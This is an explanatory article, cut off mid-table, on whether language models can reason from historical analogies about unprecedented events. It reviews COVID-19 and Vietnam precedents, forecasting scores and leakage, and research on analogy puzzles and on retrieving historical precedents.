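# Can AI models reason from historical analogies about events without precedent?

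## What it means to reason from precedent about something new

Reasoning from precedent, or by historical analogy, means drawing a conclusion about a new situation from an older one that resembles it. Governments do it in wartime, doctors in epidemics, and companies when they enter a new market. Psychologists and historians have studied for decades how well people do it. Researchers now ask the same about large language models, because these AI systems learn from text that covers more history than any one person could read. The hardest test is an *unprecedented event*, which has no close past instance, so forecasts must rest on loosely similar cases or on reasoning about causes.

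Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people tried to understand the new disease by comparing it with earlier ones. In early February 2020 many compared it with seasonal flu. According to a later article, *Does medical humanities matter?*, the press often presented flu as the bigger threat to the US at the time, but about a month later a Liverpool virologist was telling *The Times* to abandon the comparison. Others compared COVID-19 with past pandemics. In *Responding to Covid-19*, a medical-journal essay of 28 February, the philanthropist Bill Gates (2020) put the share of cases that were fatal at around 1%, between the influenza pandemics of 1957 (0.6%) and 1918 (2%). The wider public soon turned to 1918 too, and Staub and Floris (2020) found in *Down memory lane* that Google searches for "Spanish flu" jumped in March and April.

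In this example, the 1918 pandemic is the *precedent* (or source case), the past event someone draws a conclusion from. COVID-19 is the *target*, the new event they want a conclusion about. *Retrieval* is calling 1918 to mind. *Mapping* is matching its parts with those of 2020, such as virus with virus, and the deadly autumn wave of 1918 with a possible autumn wave to come.

Retrieval tends to favour cases that look alike, and in early 2020 the closest was SARS, the 2003 outbreak of another coronavirus that had also emerged in China. The two outbreaks had *surface similarity*, a likeness in visible features such as place, actors or topic. SARS was a poorer match in *structural similarity*, a likeness in the relations and causes that produce an outcome. As Gates pointed out, only people with symptoms spread SARS, whereas people with COVID-19 could pass it on before they felt ill. By the end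 of April, *The Future of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Moore, Lipsitch and colleagues, 2020) had set aside both SARS and its relative MERS and used pandemic influenza as its model instead, even though influenza viruses belong to an unrelated family. It did so for causal reasons. Both COVID-19 and pandemic influenza involved a new virus that met a population with almost no immunity, travelled by the respiratory route and spread partly through people without symptoms.

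The same contrast appears in business. Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, imagine a drone maker that wants to stop selling drones and charge by the flight hour. Managers will probably think first of cheap printers and expensive ink, because both involve a durable product and a stream of payments. But a printer company makes its profit on the ink, while the drone maker would have to pay for parts and repairs. Rolls-Royce is a better precedent, since it keeps ownership of its jet engines and charges airlines for the hours they fly, but fewer managers would think of it.

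A forecast based on a good structural match can still be wrong. Moore and colleagues also listed the differences, noting that COVID-19 had a longer incubation period than influenza (about five days against two) and spread faster. They then forecast a pandemic of 18 to 24 months, with no vaccine until at least 2021, and advised planning for a second wave larger than the first. A larger wave did hit the United States that winter. Vaccinations began slightly earlier than forecast, in December 2020, and the World Health Organization kept its emergency declaration in force until May 2023, well past the forecast. The data did not support a narrower inference from 1918, that COVID-19 would spread fastest in the cities where influenza had. *Estimating R0 from early exponential growth* (Foster, Elderd and colleagues, 2022) found a correlation of 0.114 across the same 43 US cities, too small to distinguish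 from zero, although a sample of that size cannot exclude a modest link.

The officials of 1918 had a precedent of their own, the "Russian influenza" of 1889–90. An essay from the US National Endowment for the Humanities, written in the first months of COVID-19, reports that a Washington newspaper called the new disease virtually the same as the old one and fatal only "to a slight extent". The 1918 influenza killed some 650,000 Americans. Yet a doctor in El Paso used the same precedent to warn that people must take the disease very seriously, and by early October a Connecticut newspaper had noticed that the comparison was breaking down because this influenza was killing the young and strong. Noticing that a precedent no longer fits is a separate step, and it can come after the precedent has been sensibly retrieved and mapped onto the new case.

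### Three grades of "unprecedented"

Events called "unprecedented" differ enormously in how hard they are to forecast. Forecasters can sort them using a *reference class*, which is a set of cases they treat as comparable, and a *base rate*, which is how often the outcome occurred among those cases. Moore and colleagues count eight influenza pandemics since the early 1700s, seven of which had a second substantial peak about six months after the first. With those eight as the reference class, the base rate of a second peak is 7/8, or about 0.88. A forecaster who chose earlier coronavirus outbreaks instead would have had no base rate for a second global peak, because neither SARS nor MERS became a pandemic.

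The mildest kind of unprecedented event is *new here*, meaning it has never happened in this place but is common elsewhere. To forecast one, a forecaster mostly has to look for precedents in other places. When COVID-19 first reached Spokane, in Washington State, a forecaster could take the growth of cases in Wuhan and Milan, which had already had outbreaks, and adjust for local differences.

An event is *loosely precedented* when even the closest past cases resemble it only loosely, as with COVID-19 as a worldwide event. The forecaster has a handful of cases to draw on, each similar in some respects and different in others, and the forecast depends heavily on which one gets the most weight. Base rates still exist, but they come from a few cases whose relevance is open to doubt.

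The hardest grade is *no agreed reference class*. Suppose someone asks what would happen to wages if AI systems could do nearly all office work. One forecaster will count every earlier wave of automation, after which people found other jobs. Another will answer that none of those cases belongs in the count, because no earlier machine could also do the new jobs. Informed people disagree about which cases to count, and more data about the past does not settle that disagreement.

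These grades apply to questions more than to events. In March 2020, "will Spokane's hospitals come under strain?" was a new-here question, while "how long will the pandemic last?" was loosely precedented. Wording matters too, because anything has a precedent if it is described vaguely enough, for example as "a crisis that leaders underestimated", but such a precedent is usually too general to support a forecast.

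### How well people do it

The best-known experiments on retrieval use a puzzle that the psychologist Karl Duncker devised. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. Strong rays would destroy it, but they would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weak rays harm neither. The solution is to aim many weak rays from different directions so that they converge on the tumour. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a story with the same structure before posing the puzzle. A general wants to capture a fortress at the centre of a country, but the roads to it have mines that a large force would set off. He splits the army into small groups and sends them down different roads to arrive together.

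People told to use the story did very well. In the first experiment, all ten students who had read it proposed converging rays, compared with none of the ten who had read no story. The experimenter had also prompted students as they worked, so the second experiment used printed booklets instead. There, 76% of those given the fortress story found the solution, against 8% of those given no story. A third group read a version in which the general splits his army to stage an impressive parade. The manoeuvre was the same but the reason for it was different, and only 49% found the solution. People were evidently using the structure of the problem, and they did worse when the story matched it less well.

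Most of the benefit disappears without the instruction to use the story. In the fourth experiment, students memorised three stories, including the fortress story, for what they thought was a memory test, and then tried to solve the tumour problem. When the instructions mentioned that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students solved it. Without that hint, 3 of 15 did, and two of those three gave only partial answers and said they had not thought of using the stories, so perhaps one student in fifteen noticed the analogy unaided. Both groups recalled the fortress story equally well, so forgetting cannot explain the gap. In the fifth experiment, which had no distracting stories, 43% solved the problem before a hint and 76% in total. Pedone (2001), summarising these experiments and a follow-up from 1983, gives round figures of 10% with no story, 30% with a story and no hint, and roughly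 another 50% after the hint.

The samples were small and consisted of students, and solving a puzzle differs from forecasting. But the result is directly relevant to unprecedented events, because most participants did not connect the useful precedent with the problem even though they had read it minutes earlier. An official has a harder task, searching a lifetime of half-remembered history without being told that any of it will help.

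Having a precedent can also do harm. Gick and Holyoak gave some students a story in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Afterwards, 80% of them suggested operating on the patient or inserting a tube, against 43% of the other students, although the problem rules out an operation. Even the good precedent, the fortress story, narrowed people's thinking. In the booklet experiment, students who had it offered 1.17 other ideas on average, against 2.12 for students without a story. A precedent may likewise lead a forecaster to overlook the outcome that happens.

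The classic study of reasoning from precedent in high-stakes decisions is Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992), which examines the Vietnam War. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's administration began sustained bombing of North Vietnam and then sent large numbers of ground troops to the South. Khong used interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to trace how history influenced these decisions, and found that three analogies mattered most. Munich, the 1938 conference at which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, suggested that giving way to an aggressor brings a larger war later. Korea, where American-led forces had defended the South from 1950 to 1953, suggested that US troops could save a state from a communist neighbour. Dien Bien Phu, the 1954 siege in which Vietnamese forces beat the French, suggested that a Western army would lose.

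Sceptics hold that leaders choose such comparisons to sell decisions they have already made. Khong argues that the analogies shaped the officials' thinking and that the three together can account for what the administration chose. If Khong is right, it mattered a great deal how well each analogy fit, and Korea fit poorly in one important respect. The two wars looked alike because each took place in an Asian country divided between a communist North and an American-backed South. But American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) contends that major Communist powers directed the war in Korea, whereas the war in Vietnam had roots in the country itself. On that reading, officials understood Korea correctly but were wrong to apply its lessons to Vietnam.

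One disastrous decision can't show how often analogies mislead, and in other cases they have helped. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) retells the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as the historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May saw it. President Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise American air strike on Cuba to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped persuade Kennedy against the strike. They dropped other comparisons, including the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade, as less instructive. Neustadt and May turned this habit into a drill in which people list the likenesses and differences between the two cases and keep talking if there are fewer than three of each. The drill sounds sensible, but people drew lessons from Cuba, as from Vietnam, only after they knew the outcome.

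### Putting a number on it

Neither the tumour experiments nor the Vietnam documents say how accurate anyone's forecasts were, because hardly anyone in them stated a probability. Forecasting research asks for one and scores it. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all the questions:

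Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the forecast on question i and oᵢ is its outcome. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% gets the best expected score by saying 0.7, so honest forecasting is the best strategy.

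Rare events make the score easy to misread. If an event happens once in a hundred cases, a forecaster who says 0.01 every time will average about 0.01, which looks excellent but requires no insight into which case will be the exception. The score is therefore most useful for comparing forecasters on the same questions. The usual human benchmark is the *superforecaster*, a person with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. The AI system being tested is often a *forecasting agent*, a language model with search tools and a procedure for researching a question and stating a probability. Some questions are *conditional questions*, of the form "if X happens, how likely is Y?" These matter for novel events because people often want to know the consequences of something that has not happened yet, but they are hard to score because the outcome settles the forecast only if X happens.

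### Why leakage matters so much here

A live forecast can take months or years to resolve, so researchers often use a *backtest*, which tests a model on events whose outcomes are already known while limiting it to information from before the outcome. This limit is hard to enforce because of *leakage*, which is any way the model learns the outcome it is supposed to predict. A model may have already seen any event before its *training cutoff*, the date its training text ends. Search can also leak outcomes, for instance when a model asked to forecast as of March 2020 opens a web page updated in 2022.

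Leakage inflates the score on an everyday question, but on a question about an unprecedented event it removes the difficulty being tested, because the event is not unprecedented for a model that has read about the outcome. Telling a model to ignore later knowledge does not delete that knowledge. For example, if a model with a 2025 cutoff is told to pretend that it is 1 March 2020 and say how long COVID-19 will last, it may argue carefully from the 1918 flu pandemic and reach a conclusion that matches what it has read about COVID-19.

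Testing a model on past events can also give away the precedent. In February 2020 it took some judgement to choose pandemic influenza over seasonal flu and SARS as the precedent for COVID-19. Many writers have since compared COVID-19 to the 1918 flu, so a model can repeat the pairing without comparing any causes. *Past Meets Present* (2025), a study which found that language models have good potential for finding historical analogies, uses this pair as its illustration. The tumour puzzle has the same problem, since psychologists have been publishing its answer for decades. The clean test is a question whose answer did not yet exist when the model made its forecast.

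### What a good answer would have to show

The claim that models can reason from precedent about something new needs evidence on each step, because a good result at one step can hide a failure at the next. A model's breadth of knowledge should help most with retrieval, which people do badly unprompted. But a long list of candidates is useful only to someone who can reject the bad ones, and GPT-4, now an old model, often failed to reject them when Puranam and colleagues tested it.

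Good reasoning steps are not enough, because a forecaster can choose an apt precedent, explain it well and still give a probability of 0.9 where the evidence supports 0.6. The probabilities also have to be accurate, both on questions whose answers the model could not have seen and when compared with those of skilled human forecasters. Live tournaments that put the same open questions to models and superforecasters provide the most direct evidence.

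An excellent score in a forecasting tournament doesn't show that a model can reason from historical analogies about unprecedented events if most of the questions concern things like next month's inflation figure, for which decades of base rates exist. The model also has to stay accurate as precedents become scarcer, from events that are new in one place but have happened elsewhere, to events with only loose precedents, to events with no agreed reference class. This is the hardest thing to measure because unprecedented events are rare, even fewer resolve cleanly, and a model could do very badly on the ten strangest of 300 questions without its average changing much.

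## Analogy puzzles and whether models solve them by abstraction

Historical analogies are hard to grade because scholars still argue over them, as they do over whether Korea was a fair precedent for Vietnam, and a model may have read their arguments. Psychologists avoid these problems with small puzzles that show the source and the target side by side and have an answer most people agree on. This isolates the step of mapping one onto the other.

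Since 2022 researchers have disagreed about how language models solve analogy puzzles. One side thinks models use *abstraction*, meaning they pick out a relation such as "next in order" and can apply it to any material. The other thinks models mostly match each puzzle to similar ones in their training text. The difference matters for reasoning about unprecedented events, because the training text contains no close match for them.

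### Four kinds of puzzle

The simplest analogy puzzles use letter strings. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? The last letter has moved one step along the alphabet, so most people answer i j k m. Someone could also answer i j k e, since the rule "replace the last letter with e" fits the example too. Scorers count i j k m as correct because its rule is more general.

A digit matrix is a grid of numbers with one cell missing. Suppose the first row is 2 3 4, the second is 3 4 5, and the third is 4 5 and a blank. The numbers rise by one along each row, so the blank is 6. Harder versions combine several rules in one grid.

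Four-term verbal analogies, such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to whom?", use facts about the world. The solver has to identify the relation in the first pair ("written by") and apply it to *1984*, which gives George Orwell.

Story analogies come closest to history, because the solver must compare causes. In one item from a set by the psychologist Dedre Gentner and colleagues, a mule sees some pears, suspects they are rotten, wants some to find out, and is disappointed when he can't reach them. Two other stories are about a girl called Cindy and some records she can't afford. In one, Cindy suspects the records are bad, wants to buy them to find out, and is disappointed when she can't. In the other, she wants the records, gets over her disappointment and then decides they are probably boring. The first is the better analogy, because Cindy's suspicion leads to her wish, as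 the mule's does. In the second, her low opinion of the records comes last and consoles her. Both Cindy stories have the same girl, shop and records, so surface similarity doesn't help the solver choose between them.

### GPT-3 against students

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave all four kinds of puzzle to GPT-3, a now-retired OpenAI model, and compared it mainly with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. (Holyoak had also run the 1980 tumour experiments.) The team invented the digit matrices for this study, so GPT-3 could not have seen them before.

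GPT-3 did surprisingly well on most of the puzzles. On the digit matrices, its odds of writing the right answer were about 1.9 times those of the 40 students, although the best student got every problem right. On letter strings, its odds were about 1.8 times those of 57 students, and it tended to do worse on the same problem types as they did. It matched or beat people on three of four sets of verbal analogies. The students were clearly better at the story analogies, where 15 of 54 chose correctly every time. When the two stories came from different domains, GPT-3's choices were not reliably better than guessing. Its successor, GPT-4, did better in an early trial.

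Webb and colleagues also tried the tumour problem. Given the problem alone, GPT-3 suggested injecting a radiation source into the tumour. After reading the fortress story, it proposed converging rays, and it could match the general with the doctor and the army with the rays. When two irrelevant stories accompanied the fortress story, it suggested the injection again until a prompt told it to consider the earlier stories. Most of the students in 1980 had needed the same hint. The trial was informal, but it suggests that GPT-3 was using the story, because it did not recall the textbook solution when given the problem alone.

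### Shuffling the alphabet

Critics doubted that these results showed reasoning about new problems. Hodel and West (2023) argued in *Response* that the internet is full of alphabetical sequences and tests like these, and that a model could do well by imitating them. One way to check is a *counterfactual task*, a familiar task with one of its usual conditions changed. Wu and colleagues (2023), who developed the idea in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, reasoned that a model with a general procedure should do about as well on the changed task, whereas one with habits fitted to the usual version should do worse.

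The obvious way to change letter-string puzzles is to shuffle the alphabet. Hodel and West used an order that begins x y l k w b f z t n and ends p d i c s e.

In a puzzle with a reordered alphabet, n comes straight after t, and s comes straight after c. If b f z t becomes b f z n, what does p d i c become? The rule is to replace the last letter with the next one, so the answer is p d i s. A solver who slips back into the ordinary alphabet will answer p d i d, and one who simply changes the last letter to n will answer p d i n.

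Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, applied this method systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, made seven versions of each, and added two "alphabets" of symbols. They tested 136 people and three OpenAI models. Across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people got 75.3% right, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well however strange the alphabet was, while the models did worse on shuffled alphabets and worse again on symbols. The models could follow the new order, and GPT-4 could name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet at least 99% of the time, but it often failed when it had to work out for itself that "next" was the relevant relation.

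About 39% of people's wrong answers followed some other valid rule, like i j k e above, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's.

Lewis and Mitchell's longer 2024 study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended the method to other puzzles. When the blank in the digit matrices was moved from the bottom-right corner to a random cell, people's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 77.1%, while GPT-4's fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, even though GPT-4 could say where the blank was. On the story analogies, GPT-4 chose correctly 18 times out of 18 when the right story came first and 13 out of 18 when it came second. People scored 78% in both orders.

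People had a large advantage only on the simplest problems. When the target differed from the source in one further respect, such as letters that ran backwards or came in pairs, their accuracy on letter strings fell to 35.8%, close to GPT-3's 33.3%.

### Was it analogy or counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that models did fail on shuffled alphabets, but for a different reason. They argued that a model has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list to solve such a problem, and that language models of that time were bad at counting. If so, the failures came from poor counting rather than poor analogical reasoning.

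Webb, Holyoak and Lu tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run its own code. In the journal version (2025), published under the same title, GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of the shuffled problems, well below people. With code it did about as well as people, and it used the code only to convert letters into positions, without being told to. When the same system was told not to run code, it scored 22.5%, so running code did account for the improvement. Letting GPT-4 reason in words first helped somewhat, but it still did worse than people. GPT-4 was also poor at the skill suspected of limiting it, and could name the distance between two letters only 10.8% of the time.

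That last figure and the 99% that Lewis and Mitchell reported can both be right because they come from different questions. Finding the next letter only requires reading along a list, while naming a distance requires counting.

Lewis and Mitchell were not persuaded. They answered that understanding "next" and "previous" is enough to solve p d i c, without knowing that p is the 21st letter. They also noted that code helped less on two of the six problem types, sorting a string and repairing a string with a wrong letter, where numbering the letters is less useful. Webb and colleagues see converting letters to numbers as the same thing people do when they recast an unfamiliar problem as a familiar one.

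Much of the dispute is about which skills count as analogy and which only support it. As Lewis and Mitchell said, GPT-4 could not robustly solve these problems on its own. But a person who can solve a problem once they have a pencil has probably understood it, and GPT-4 still had to find the rule itself when it had tools. Performance with tools matters more for forecasting, since a forecasting agent may use any tools.

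### How current models do

The scores above are for models from 2022 to 2024. In November 2026, Long, Xu and Parhi tested five newer models on Webb and colleagues' shuffled-alphabet problems, with 1,200 problems for each model (*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*). Half the problems used neighbouring letters and half used letters two places apart.

| Model (maker) | Neighbouring letters | Steps of two |
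|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI), high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 (Moonshot AI) | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu AI) | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in the earlier study averaged 51.5% on the steps of two, so GPT-5.4 scored far above the human average on the test where GPT-4 did poorly. Even at its lowest reasoning setting, it reached 89.3% on neighbouring letters. Long and colleagues mention no code tool, so it seems the best models can now do the counting themselves.

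Progress is uneven, however. GLM-5.3's accuracy fell by half when the steps widened, and on the problems that require repairing a string it got 7% right, compared with 3% for Qwen and 48% for Kimi. A model with a general concept of an ordered list should not fail so badly on one use of it.

The test uses a single shuffled alphabet that researchers published in 2023 and have reused since, so it may be in newer models' training data. The wide spread of scores suggests that exposure alone is not enough to succeed, but a new alphabet would be a better test.

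*LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues, 2024) avoids familiar sequences by pairing words with strings of symbols. In one item, a square goes with C C C, a rectangle with c c c and a circle with C C, and the solver must say what goes with an oval. The stretched shape takes lower case, so the answer is c c. The best models of the time matched people in several versions of the task, but changing the order of the lines or inserting an irrelevant one, such as a pillow paired with "A P", affected them more than it affected people. Historical cases also contain many irrelevant details.

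The best-known abstraction test for AI is ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The organisers design every puzzle to need a different rule. In December 2024 the ARC Prize organisation, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7% on the original version, and 87.5% with far more computing. GPT-4o had scored about 5%. OpenAI had trained o3 partly on the public practice puzzles. These scores are two years old, so they are a minimum for what models can do now, and the organisers have since released harder versions.

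### Looking inside the models

A correct answer doesn't show how a model reached it, so some researchers examine the model's internal activity. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) studied two sizes of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. They looked for *concept vectors*, patterns of numbers inside the model that each represent an idea, such as "opposite". If the model represents the idea abstractly, the pattern should stay much the same whether the question is in English or French, open-ended or multiple-choice.

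For "opposite" and "category" it largely did. Adding the pattern for "opposite" to the model's internal activity made it more likely to answer with opposites, so the model was using it. For "previous" and "next" the researchers found no stable pattern, only separate ones for each kind of list or question. The larger model still named the previous or next item in familiar lists, such as the days of the week, 98% of the time. The lack of a general idea showed on letter strings, where the larger model's accuracy was 35% with the ordinary alphabet, 10% with two letters moved, and zero with ten or more moved. The method can miss ideas that a model stores in more complicated ways, and each alphabet had only 20 questions.

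The gap between "next" and "previous" problems supports this reading, because a model using a single idea of order would do equally well on both. The larger Llama model got almost none of the "previous" letter-string items right. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, a 2026 study of small Gemma and Qwen models, found that they largely solved "next" problems after two examples but did worse on "previous" ones.

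Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, examined four-term analogies like the Austen and Orwell one in three other small models. They kept only items where the model knew both facts and could not guess the answer from the third word alone. The relation ("author of") was usually present in a model's internal activity when it answered correctly and often missing when it failed.

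Lee and colleagues then corrected up to 38.4% of the wrong answers by replacing the first pair with one that had worked elsewhere. For those still wrong, they copied the model's internal representation of the second term ("Jane Austen") into the position of the linking word "as", which corrected up to 38.1% more. So models can represent the right relation but fail to apply it to the new case. People tend to have more trouble finding the relation, and once they see it they can apply it fairly easily.

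The same study tested models on story analogies in which the wrong option shared many nouns with the source. When a model answered correctly, its internal representation of the source aligned more closely with the analogous story. When it answered wrongly, the representation often aligned with the wrong option, so surface similarity was misleading the model. All these studies used models much weaker than GPT-5.4, and they can't show whether its near-perfect scores rest on a general idea of order or on very accurate tracking of individual items.

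### Longer stories and larger pools

Real cases are longer than strings of letters. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 340 short sentences for *ANALOBENCH* that people had written or checked, and grouped those that make the same point, such as "You can't pour from an empty cup" and "A fallen tree cannot provide shade". GPT-4 then expanded each sentence into one story of about 10 sentences and another of about 30, which kept the relation but buried it in detail. In one task a model picks the best analogy from four options, and in the other it searches about 200 stories for analogies.

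GPT-4 trailed people by 6.9% on the one-sentence versions and by 28.8% on the 30-sentence ones. Larger models did better on short items, but size helped very little with long stories or with the large pool. Ye and colleagues tested models that are now old, and the gap may have closed. The pattern is still relevant to history, since a real precedent is a very long story in which most of the details are irrelevant.

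StoryAnalogy, another test from that period, had similar results. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, a 2026 survey, reports that people chose the right story 85.7% of the time, ChatGPT 44.2% and GPT-3 35.8%. Guessing would give 25%.

One response is to abstract the stories first and compare them afterwards. Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do this with a system called YARN, described in *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-Derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*. A language model splits each story into events and relabels them in more general terms. "Johnny had too many projects" becomes a workload problem, a struggle, and the main event of the story. A separate program then pairs the events of two stories one to one and scores the fit. Johnny's workload can pair with the end of a relationship in another story,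 because both are struggles and the main events of their stories.

Adding these abstractions consistently improved results, and the system did as well as or better than language models that compared the stories directly. Such a system helps most when surface and structural similarities conflict. Earlier tests had found that models did about as well as people when analogous stories also looked alike, but often did worse than guessing when the analogous stories looked different and a lookalike was among the choices. The system still sometimes abstracted at the wrong level and missed causes that a story implied without stating, and forecasters who use history face the same difficulties.

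Prompting can also draw out better analogies from strong models. In Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash proposed solutions to biomedical research problems. Without further instruction, the models kept returning to a few familiar methods, and asking them to borrow from other fields increased variety only a little. The researchers then told them to list the objects in the problem and the relations between them, and to look for another field with the same relations. One result compared a drug implant in the body with a leaking underground storage tank, since both release a substance that spreads through uneven material. With this instruction, more than half of the proposed solutions counted as novel, compared with 1.6% to 9% when the models were not told to look in other fields. Novel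 analogies are not necessarily sound, but the team tested four of the borrowed methods and got good results. Like the students with the fortress story, the models had an ability that they did not use until they were explicitly told to.

### What a puzzle leaves out

The early COVID-19 pandemic is easy to turn into a puzzle of this kind. In 1918 a new respiratory virus reached a population with almost no immunity, and a larger second wave followed. In 2020 a new respiratory virus reaches a population with almost no immunity. What follows? Any current model could answer "a larger second wave", which would have been right for the United States.

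But the puzzle's writer has already done the difficult part by choosing influenza over SARS, picking immunity and route of spread from hundreds of facts about each disease, and leaving out everything that did not match. Letter-string puzzles use a 26-letter alphabet and one of six possible changes, so the solver can see all of the few relations involved. The stories do involve causes but mostly state them, whereas historians often disagree about what caused an event.

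The puzzles also guarantee that the analogy holds. One of the four options is always right, and a solver who finds the rule is certain to get the answer. In history, the right response may be that no precedent fits. A score of 99% on letter strings therefore doesn't measure whether a model can reject a precedent or sensibly estimate the odds that one applies.

Failures on these tests are therefore more informative than successes. If a model loses track of "next" when the alphabet changes, or picks the first story because it comes first, there is good reason to doubt that it can handle messier comparisons. The best current models no longer make the first mistake, but they have not been shown to handle messier comparisons.

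The puzzles also don't require solvers to recall analogies from memory. Webb and colleagues acknowledged in their first paper that they had tested only material given to the model, while people also search long-term memory for past situations that might help. Even in AnaloBench, solvers choose from a large pool that someone else compiled and that is sure to contain a good match.

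## Finding and matching historical precedents

Using a precedent to reason about a real event requires finding past cases that might help and rejecting the ones that don't fit. Researchers have tested models on both steps, but in far fewer experiments than on letter-string analogies, and mostly with models that have since been replaced.

### What models know about history

A model can't recall a precedent it never learned, and in 2024 this was a serious limit. HiST-LLM, a benchmark from that year, contains expert-level questions about past societies, each with four possible answers. GPT-4-Turbo did best, with a balanced accuracy of 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. (Balanced accuracy gives each type of answer equal weight, so a model gains nothing by always choosing the most common one.) Every model has learned about the 1918 influenza, but gaps are more likely in obscure history. A model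 with such gaps will tend to offer the famous cases, which people also think of first.

A precedent is also of little use without some idea of why it turned out as it did, which historians work out by weighing evidence. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProHist-Bench to test this skill, because earlier benchmarks mostly measured breadth of knowledge or understanding of words. Its 400 expert-selected questions cover the Chinese imperial examination, through which people competed for government posts for more than 1,300 years. The subject is narrow, but using a precedent is closer to arguing from sources than to remembering dates.

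The newest models probably perform much better than the 2024 results. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Benjamin Breen (2026) tried GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on unsolved historical problems, such as tracing alchemical knowledge and decoding seventeenth-century letters. He concluded that groups of historians working with such models would make numerous advances, which was not the case a year earlier. But he expects the models to do best where the sources are fully digitised and, most importantly, where someone can clearly prove or disprove a solution. The question "which past event is most like this one?" has no provable answer, so skill at archival research may not carry over to choosing precedents.

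### Asking a model for a precedent

In *Past Meets Present*, Nianqi Li and colleagues gave models the name and description of an event and asked for an analogous past event. The first test set had 20 events with well-known analogies, which the team collected from web pages and articles and used as standard answers. Models had probably seen those answers in training, so the team added a second set of 160 events without a generally recognised analogy, with 50 each from war, politics, and culture and society, and 10 from economics.

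One way to find a historical precedent is to search a fixed pool of events. In one study, the pool was a collection from Google Arts & Culture. A program converted each event's description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings got similar numbers. The simplest method returned the event whose numbers were closest to those of the new event. A second method had the model choose among the ten closest events.

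The other way is to let the model draw on what it learned in training, and the team tried four methods of doing this. The first just asked for an analogous event. The second had the model propose ten candidates and choose one after reading their descriptions. Models sometimes invent events, so before the choice a program checked on Wikipedia that each candidate was real. The third method added a step in which the model briefly summarized each event's topic, background, process and result, and then compared the summaries.

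The fourth method, *self-reflection*, used the model in two roles, one to propose five candidates and the other to criticise them and either pick one or send the set back with advice. In an example from the instructions, the new event is COVID-19 and the candidates are the 2022 South Asian floods and a 1937 typhoid outbreak in Croydon. The critic rejects the floods as a different subject and the Croydon outbreak as too small, and advises looking for epidemics with a global impact. When the candidates are the Spanish flu and the Cold War, it accepts the flu. The team hoped that this criticism would reduce what it called stereotypes, meaning answers that share a country or a person with the new event but miss its central idea.

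### How the team scored an analogy

The 160 events in the second set had no right answers, so the team needed another way to grade them. GPT-4 summarised both events under the same four headings, and then rated from 1 to 4 how similar the summaries were at an abstract level. A program measured their literal similarity, which is the number of words the two summaries share divided by the number of different words in both together. A good analogy was one with high abstract similarity and low literal similarity:

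Score = Σ w × A × max(0.35 − L, 0)

The sum runs over the four headings. A is the abstract rating, L is the literal similarity, and w is the weight of the heading: 0.5 for topic, 1 for background, and 2 each for process and result. Suppose GPT-4 gives the results of two events an abstract rating of 3 out of 4, and the summaries share 10% of their words. The result heading then adds 2 × 3 × 0.25 = 1.5 to the score. The highest possible total is 7.7.

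The penalty for shared words can reverse the order of two analogies. If the results are rated a full 4 but the summaries share 20% of their words, the heading adds only 2 × 4 × 0.15 = 1.2, which is less than the looser analogy received. This is a poor rule for forecasting, though it may suit someone who wants a fresh comparison. When COVID-19 reached Spokane, the most useful precedents were outbreaks of the same disease in Wuhan and Milan, and the formula would lower their scores for being so similar.

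To check the formula, the team asked three history undergraduates to rank four analogies for each event in the first set. The students agreed with one another almost perfectly, and the automatic scores correlated with their rankings at 0.73. However, the team chose the weights and the 0.35 threshold that best matched those same rankings, so the correlation would probably be weaker on new events.

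The main experiment used GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 3.1 8B, both old models now. The average scores were as follows.

| Method | GPT-3.5, known analogy | Llama, known analogy | GPT-3.5, no known analogy | Llama, no known analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
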